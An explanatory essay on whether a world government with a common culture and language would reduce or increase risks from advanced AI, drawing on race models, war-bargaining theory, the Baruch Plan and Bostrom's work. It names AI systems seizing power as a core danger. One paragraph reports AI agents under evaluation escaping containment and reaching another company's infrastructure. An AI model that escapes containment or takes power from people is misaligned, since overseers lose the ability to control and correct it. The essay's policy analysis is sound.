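# Would a World State with a Global Culture and a Common Language Make Advanced AI Safer or More Dangerous?

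## What a world state is, and which AI risks it might change

A world state, or world government, is a single government with final authority over all of humanity. None has ever existed. Philosophers have debated the idea for centuries, mostly as a way to end war, and advanced AI (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people or better) adds a new question to that debate. Rivalry between countries increases several of the dangers that researchers expect from advanced AI, and a world state would remove that rivalry or turn it into domestic politics. But it would also concentrate final authority in one government, just when AI could make such authority much harder to take back. The question here is whether advanced AI would carry less risk or more if humanity lived under one democratic government with a shared culture and a common language.

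The scenario has three parts, which can exist separately. North and South Korea share a language but have no common government, while Switzerland has one government and four national languages. Political union determines who can give orders to AI developers and punish those that disobey. A global culture, meaning values, norms and institutions that are largely the same everywhere, affects what people ask of AI and whether anyone notices a mistake that everyone shares. A common language is one that nearly everyone can use in public life, whether or not local languages survive. It makes it easier for people to negotiate and check each other's work, but also for one speaker to reach the whole world. Some of these effects may make AI safer while others make it more dangerous. For example, political union might end an arms race, while a uniform culture might leave fewer critics to catch the government's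 errors.

### One government with a monopoly on force

The standard definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that a state can be defined only by the means peculiar to it, which is physical force, and not by its aims. A community is a state if it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. The claim has to succeed in practice, so a charter that announces an authority does not create a state if nobody obeys. Force is "legitimate" in this sense if people regard it as rightful, whether or not it is just. People other than the state's own officers may also use force, but only as far as the state permits.

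A world state's territory is the whole Earth. Provinces might keep police forces, and the old nations might keep their parliaments, but none could keep an army against the central government's will.

Weber's test doesn't specify what else such a government must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) gives a more demanding list from Richard Falk, a scholar of international law: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Falk thought that humane government of the world was more likely, and more desirable, without a world state. Neither definition requires democracy. A conqueror's empire over the whole Earth would pass Weber's test once its subjects accepted it as rightful. Democracy is an added assumption, and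 much of the disagreement about the safety of a world state is over whether democracy would last.

### The United Nations, a federation and a singleton

The United Nations is far from being a world state. It has no monopoly on force, and on most matters its members are bound only by what they have agreed to. The need for their agreement slowed AI regulation in November 2026, when more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Because every member state has to agree, the delegates gave themselves two more years and left open whether the eventual rules will be binding.

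The other episode concerned a much milder text, a draft resolution to affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. A UN committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the organisation is often criticised for having to wait for enough consensus among its members before it can address an issue. She considers AI a partial exception because the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, but those discussions have not produced a binding rule.

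In a world state, a legislature could settle such matters by majority vote, and its laws would bind those who had voted against them. This gain is limited, because a parliament as divided as that committee could easily pass a weak law or none, and a majority can be wrong about a technology.

A world federation is a world state whose central government has the final say on a few matters, chiefly war, and leaves the rest to its members. It still counts as a world state as long as the members cannot raise their own armies or leave at will. If they can, it is a confederation, closer to the European Union. For AI, the central government's specific powers matter as much as its existence. A federation with powers only over war could ban an AI weapon, but it might have no authority over a company training a dangerous system for commercial use.

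The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a wider term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

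Bostrom also counts cases without a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could have the same effect if its followers favored each other and could detect cheaters, so that outsiders would benefit from joining.

A world state is therefore not automatically a singleton. Bostrom notes that a government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A world government that could be toppled by a coup or defeated by a secretly built AI would not qualify either, because it would have Weber's monopoly on force without the power to protect it. His example of a singleton based on shared values suggests that a global culture could in principle serve some of a world state's functions without any government. But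 agreement on nearly everything may not be enough, because two nations could still race each other to build advanced AI if each wants to win.

### From Kant's league to the one-world movement

The basic argument for a world state dates back to at least the early fourteenth century, when Dante held that if two equal rulers quarrel, a third must have authority over both. Thomas Hobbes used similar reasoning in 1651 to justify the state, but did not extend it to the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought lawlessness between states was more bearable than lawlessness between individuals, because a state protects its subjects' livelihoods even while it threatens its neighbours. His reason becomes weaker as weapons improve. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that modern destructive technology leaves states as exposed to one another as Hobbes's individuals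 were, although he rejects a world state as the remedy.

Immanuel Kant gave the fullest account of the dilemma in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that states with no common law above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because none has any security against the others. The only rational way out, he thought, was for states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals had, and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include all the peoples of the Earth. But states do not want this, and "reject in practice what is correct in theory". Kant therefore settled for a "negative surrogate", a league that would keep the peace without the power to compel its members. He conceded that there would still be a constant danger of war breaking out again.

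In the essay's *First Supplement*, Kant still gave a reason to prefer separate states. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that first stifles what is good and then falls into anarchy. This argument contains two fears, that a world government would be too strong and that it would be too weak, and both apply to AI. A weak government could not find and stop a hidden AI project, while a strong one could stop its own critics. Kant added that nature uses differences of language and religion to keep peoples from merging. These differences feed hatred and supply pretexts for war, but they also preserve many centres of power, and he thought lively competition between them would support a better peace than despotism could. In his view, a common language and culture would therefore remove both a cause of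 war and a barrier to despotism. Opponents of world government often cite the passage, but Kant was criticizing a universal monarchy, and a world republic remained his ideal.

The idea became a mass movement only after the atomic bombings of August 1945. In 1946 Albert Einstein wrote that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. In February 1947 five American groups merged into the United World Federalists. Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, a history of the organisation's rise and fall, notes that its full name included its goal of a "World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". The founding groups had about 18,000 members in total, and by 1949 the organisation had 45,000 in 720 local chapters. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans favoured abolishing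 national armed forces and leaving the peace to an international police force, while 24% were opposed. In 1948 Connecticut voters backed the federalists' position in a referendum by 130,548 to 11,467.

In June 1949, 91 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make it a fundamental objective of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation with "defined and limited powers". *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) reports that 21 senators joined them, though Wofford is a sympathetic witness, having founded the movement's student organisation. Support for the movement peaked with this resolution. Soviet leaders saw the Western plans as a way to impose American capitalism on the world. War broke out in Korea, and the House Un-American Activities Committee subjected the United World Federalists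 to an investigation that the commentary service PeaceVoice describes as gruelling. Yoder partly blames the federalists themselves, who answered the charge of disloyalty by defending the UN as a tool for containing the Soviet Union.

Fear of a new weapon had made world government popular in the United States within a few years, but the two strongest powers still did not trust each other, and without that trust the support of American majorities had little effect. The federalists knew the world had little unity, and their first president, Cord Meyer, chose a federal design partly because he thought a closer union would need more. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was gloomier about this lack of unity. He thought a world government without a social and cultural basis would have to rule by authoritarian means.

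Bostrom's note of 2005 moved the argument from nuclear weapons to technologies that did not yet exist. He listed four problems that a singleton could solve and that a world of many independent powers perhaps could not:

- Arms races in powerful new weapons, which are costly even when they do not end in war.
- A race to colonise space that would burn up resources which everyone might have shared.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and used it against the rest. A singleton formed beforehand might have divided the benefits more fairly.
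- Evolutionary pressure that pushes a population towards a future nobody would want.

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket". He argued only that such problems may be unsolvable among many independent powers. If treaties or some other arrangement between separate states can solve them, the case for a singleton is much weaker.

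### Five dangers from advanced AI

A world state might change some AI risks but not others, so it helps to consider them separately. Barnett and Scher (2025) name four core dangers in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Bostrom's last problem is a fifth danger.

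- Loss of control over AI: AI systems take power from humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests. Barnett and Scher think that this would probably end in human extinction, and that it is the default result if developers soon build AI far beyond human ability.
- Misuse by people: malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with the help of AI, for example with a biological weapon.
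- War between powers: great powers come into conflict over AI, with catastrophic results.
- Lasting authoritarian rule: a harmful regime or set of values becomes so firmly established that almost nothing can remove it. Researchers call this lock-in.
- Slow harm from competition: no machine rebels and nobody attacks, but companies and countries keep making choices that they would rather avoid, because a rival who made them first would win. Over decades the sum of those choices could be a world that almost nobody would have picked.

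Barnett and Scher also name conditions that make the core dangers worse. One is racing, which leaves developers less time to be cautious and to notice signs of trouble. Another is the spread of powerful AI to many actors, which means more people could misuse it and makes a coordinated pause harder. A world state would affect the first three dangers largely through these two conditions.

Strong global control of AI may reduce the risk of lasting authoritarian rule, or lock-in, less than it reduces other risks. Barnett and Scher want such control, but did not find a version of it that kept the risk of lock-in low. They rated four possible paths for AI development as low, middling or high on each danger. An American government project that races to dominate the world scored low on misuse, since few people would have access to the technology, and high on everything else. The path they recommend,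 a coordinated global halt, scored middling on lock-in and low on the other three dangers. None of the four paths is a world state, and the ratings are judgements, not measurements.

AI systems in late 2026 can act autonomously and are skilled enough to get past the limits their developers set. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. No body has coercive authority over all the developers of such systems. National governments have it only over companies on their own soil. In June, a US directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The US cannot give such an order to a laboratory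 in China, and the UN cannot give one to any developer. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. The countries that host the leading developers would first have to agree to obey it.

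## How fewer rivals could mean more care in building AI

No government can give orders to every developer of advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself how careful to be while its rivals try to get ahead. Precautions take time and computing power, and the first to finish may gain a great deal. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. The models help explain why developers take risks they would prefer to avoid and how a world state might change their incentives, but they cannot predict how likely a disaster is.

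### A race between several teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. The rules are simple:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
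- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

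The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is large, the best team is usually well ahead, so the others gain little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s and a team values its own success e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

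s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) if μ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and the risk is 0.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning would be worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.005, because its AI would be one percentage point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With five teams, that extra risk would affect it in only a fifth of cases. A team with many rivals will probably lose the race whatever it does, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

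If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The best team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e, which is just low enough that the second team has no reason to take more risk and overtake it. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes almost no precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is smaller than e. When μ is at least e, the risk is higher than that expression by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

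Armstrong and colleagues also solved an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

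### How unity would change the race

In the model's terms, political union could reduce the number of teams (n), a shared culture could reduce enmity between them (e), and a common language could increase what they know about each other. This mapping is rough and only an illustration, since Armstrong and colleagues did not write about world government. They did recommend merging teams, and they suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations and agreeing on common aims.

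If no team has any information and enmity is at its maximum, going from five teams to two reduces the risk from 80% to 50%. Halving enmity while keeping five teams reduces it from 80% to 60%. Doing both reduces it to 0. The combined effect depends on shared culture making rivals less hostile, which is an empirical question outside the model.

Merging teams can also increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only the weaker teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and a little over 1% with five. But the risk is already small in such cases, so this is only a weak argument against merging.

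More information can raise or lower the risk, depending on what teams already know. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) who know neither their own capability nor each other's face a 50% risk, which rises to 67% once they know both. With half the enmity (e = 0.5), the risk rises from 0 to 42%. A common language could therefore make the race more dangerous if it makes a rival's progress easier to follow. But complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point in 2026, when AI companies publish test results for each new model. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' makes no difference at e = 1 and lowers the risk from 56% to 42% at e = 0.5.

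### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one with the lower score can still win. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves a state's odds. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score is certain to win, and the full-information results match those of the 2013 model.

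More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that one is far ahead and compete less hard, or find that they are close and sacrifice more safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In an example with strong enmity, private knowledge became safer once decisiveness (m) rose above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 65% chance of winning. Complete ignorance remained at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

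They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of this race. But information sped up the satellite race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which made President Eisenhower speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

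A laboratory can know how good a rival's AI is without having access to the research behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings about AI capabilities immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry for the prize, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A world state would have no foreign rivals, so a rule requiring publication would be easier to defend. But publication could also give dangerous knowledge to criminals, which Gan's model does not include.

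A common language would make published research easier to read, but it would not give companies a reason to publish, and they could still hide their systems from people who speak the same language. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can both go slowly as long as each sees what the other is doing. If a firm can keep its newest system hidden until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so speeding up becomes more attractive. A government with the right to inspect laboratories could do more to limit this secrecy than a shared language could.

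### Why developers race against their own wishes

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what prevents two such firms from stopping. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

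If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they will stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, a firm that stops may lose a great deal before its rival follows, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. Distrust can also keep them racing. In a version where both firms would rather stop immediately if the other did too, both race until disaster is certain if they suspect strongly enough that their rival will never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

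A world government could order both firms to stop on the same day, so neither would have to trust the other. But rivals might also be able to build trust without a world government. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examined a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing even if the other holds back, so someone has to punish cheating. In a trust dilemma, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a treaty with good inspections might be enough to slow the race, which would weaken the case for a world state.

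Their account also explains how a cautious government can take an enormous risk. Suppose that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. A world state would have no such rival. Its government would weigh the 10% risk only against the benefits of the technology, and it could wait until the risk was lower.

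Not every model suggests that laboratories would show restraint. In Gan's model, the laboratories would do best together at a slow pace, but each could still gain by speeding up, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The models disagree largely because they differ on how dangerous AI is and how much of the danger the racers count. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms always race when the risk is low, may race or go slowly when it is moderate, and go slowly when it is high. These firms count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A risk that two companies find acceptable may therefore be far too high for the public, and a government could force them to take that difference into account.

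*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

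### A sole developer can still fail

The 2013 formula needs at least two teams, because it comes from comparing a team's chance of winning with its rivals' chances. It therefore can't show that the risk disappears when there is only one developer. A lone team in the model would choose s = 1, since it has nobody to outrun, and would then be perfectly safe, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that any team can be totally safe if it goes slowly enough. A real developer can try hard to be safe and still misunderstand the system it is building.

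A sole developer may also choose to take risks. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculated that a firm with the technology to itself would keep advancing it until the growth in profit from further progress no longer outweighed the added danger, which can be well past the point where the danger begins. Competing firms go at least that far and often further, so rivalry adds to the risk but is not its only source. A world government would not think exactly like a company, but it too would want cures, economic growth and protection against rebels. The first atomic bomb shows that a project can continue after the rival that prompted it is defeated. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, but the United States tested its bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

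Slowing AI development helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, each extra month adds safety knowledge but also another month of living with a dangerous system. If safety research produced nothing, slower development would only prolong the danger, and neither competing laboratories nor a common authority would have reason to slow down. A monopoly that neglected safety research would therefore gain little from having no rivals.

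A monopoly would also lose a source of correction. Separate teams try different methods, and rivals have the skill and motive to point out each other's flaws. A monopoly that chose the wrong method might have nobody able to show it a better one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI or many will shape the future, describes the extreme case, in which a single AI comes to control everything. Its makers then have only one chance to give it the right goals, and it doesn't matter that the runner-up might have succeeded. A milder form of the problem already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if hospitals, banks and other critical services all rely on a few AI models, a fault in one model can disrupt many of them at once.

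Rival teams offer more protection if the first serious failure would be survivable, because other developers could learn from it and having several methods in use would be an advantage. If the first failure would kill everyone, as in all of these race models, a second team with a better method cannot help, and each additional team adds another chance of failure. When Gan assumed that each laboratory brings its own fixed amount of danger, total risk rose with each increase in the number of laboratories from one to five.

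A world government could let several teams try different methods, make them share what they learn about safety, and limit how fast they all go. This would keep some of the benefits of competition without an uncontrolled race. But the teams would all depend on the same government for permission, and perhaps for money, so they might hesitate to say that its rules were wrong.

### Rivals under one government

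The n in the race model counts teams, and a world state would not automatically reduce it. If two countries with a total of five laboratories united, there would still be five laboratories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) follows common practice by treating the race as a contest between two players, such as the United States and China, but it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies race for money and there is no foreign enemy.

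Union might still reduce enmity, because a country that loses a race to a hostile power may fear for its survival, while a company that loses to a domestic competitor loses customers. In the 2013 model with no information, halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, leaving most of the danger in place. Ministries and regions might also become rivals. Two ministries might each want to control the government's main AI project, and regions might offer looser rules to attract data centres.

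Gan's figures suggest that a rule binding every laboratory would reduce the risk far more than removing one competitor would. In his starting case, three laboratories each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
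|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 69 | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate of the real danger. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single number, but the comparison also depends on his assumptions about how quickly safety research advances. To achieve the best result, laboratories would have to limit the computing power they use to make AI more capable to only 0.06% of their total. A government that could impose no more than a year's delay would achieve a much smaller improvement, about the same as removing one of the three competitors.

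Safety rules alone are weaker. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% cut the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would have fallen further if the laboratories had not responded to the lower danger by moving faster. Limits on speed would prevent this reaction. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race within one country, in which government purchasing and taxes on development also reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers, or a cautious public project that competes with private firms, can help in some conditions.

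The United States shows that a government with authority over rival developers may decide not to slow them. On 29 September 2026, after Amodei and other company heads had spoken in favour of slowing the most advanced AI development, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee at each company. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company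 still has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.

Competition with China gives American leaders a reason to avoid such limits. A world government would not have that reason, but it could have others, such as tax revenue, impatient voters or the influence of the companies. It might also set limits that are too strict. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms, and limits on the number of developers would be especially open to that abuse.

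Even a government determined to slow AI could not rely on laboratories' promises to slow down. If one of Gan's laboratories adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. If all of them adopt it, each can gain by speeding up again. A world government would have to be able to detect and stop any laboratory that did so.

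## Whether one government could enforce limits on dangerous AI

A law against reckless AI development would differ from an agreement between rivals, because a third party would enforce it. The political scientist James Fearon's theory of war helps explain why this matters. War is costly for both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes miss such a bargain.

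One obstacle is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and can get better terms by exaggerating both. Neither side can therefore rely on what the other says, and risking a war may be the only convincing way to show strength.

The other obstacle is that neither side can bind itself to keep a bargain. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an "effective sheriff", neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal will not be alive to retaliate.

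The same problem arises between countries when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose the stronger country has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if its rival does. It will now attack unless it gets at least 65 of the disputed 100, and the weaker country will attack unless it gets at least 45. Together they require 110, so no division can prevent war. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had often caused wars. He thought wars more often began when a declining country attacked because it feared the terms a growing rival would later impose. The rival can promise to be moderate, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger.

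Advanced AI could shift power between countries very quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that both obstacles, especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

A treaty does not remove these obstacles, because the countries that sign it must also police it. If one of them cheats, the others can complain, withdraw or fight. A world government could search a laboratory without its owner's consent and punish anyone who broke the rules. But laboratories could still hide their work from inspectors, and a province might rebel if it expected the central government to become overwhelmingly powerful. No higher authority could make the world government keep its own promises. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names two other ways to stop harmful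 competition: strong coordination between separate powers, and technology that makes defence much easier than attack.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

With the Baruch Plan, the United States tried to give an international atomic energy authority some of the powers of a world government. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this attempt for lessons about technologies such as AI.

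The proposal began as a report for the State Department, written largely by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a UN agency own the world's supply of uranium and other bomb materials and run every atomic activity that had a military use. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than immediate punishment.

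President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", Baruch said in a speech on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Williams, 2005, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment). He had made the proposal much tougher. Under his version, no country could veto a decision on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later.

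Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Under his plan, countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would set penalties for violations in its own laws. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

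Both of Fearon's obstacles appear here. The Soviet Union had little to bargain with except American ignorance about its research and its uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. The Americans would then have lost little by abandoning the plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. They also see a general trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's survival.

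Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but critics at the time, including Wallace, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten it with war whether or not it had a veto. Abolishing the veto made the plan look more like a law, but the UN would still have had no police force that could stop a superpower.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. They warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from atomic energy in important ways. Private companies develop most AI, it is already in use throughout the economy, and it is harder to monitor than bomb tests. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union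 did.

An established world state would have no rival superpower to persuade, so it would not face the problem that defeated Baruch. But countries would face that problem while forming the state, since they would have to decide who disarmed first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes a broader case for stronger enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His argument has five steps:

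1. Humanity will probably keep inventing things, and it cannot un-invent them.
2. The urn may contain a black ball. Bostrom sets the threshold at an event that kills at least 15% of the world's people, or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade.
3. A black ball would very probably cause such a disaster under present conditions, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.
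4. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, and changing everyone's motives is close to impossible.
5. General protection therefore requires two new capacities. One is preventive policing that can stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance that can make states cooperate on the gravest matters.

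The hypothesis itself covers only the second and third steps. Bostrom describes four kinds of black ball, which call for different kinds of protection:

| Bostrom's scenario | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can make a weapon of mass destruction, and a few people use it | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon first | Global governance |
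| Worse global warming | Very many people each profit from a slightly harmful act | Global governance and, usually, ordinary regulation |
| Surprising strangelets | People use a technology that they wrongly believe to be safe | Greater caution, which neither capacity guarantees |

AI could produce any of these. A system that helped untrained people make a deadly virus would resemble easy nukes. Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in the same category as a safe first strike, because competition gives developers a reason to take serious risks. A world state could help most with this race, but it would help least if its own experts were mistaken about a system's safety.

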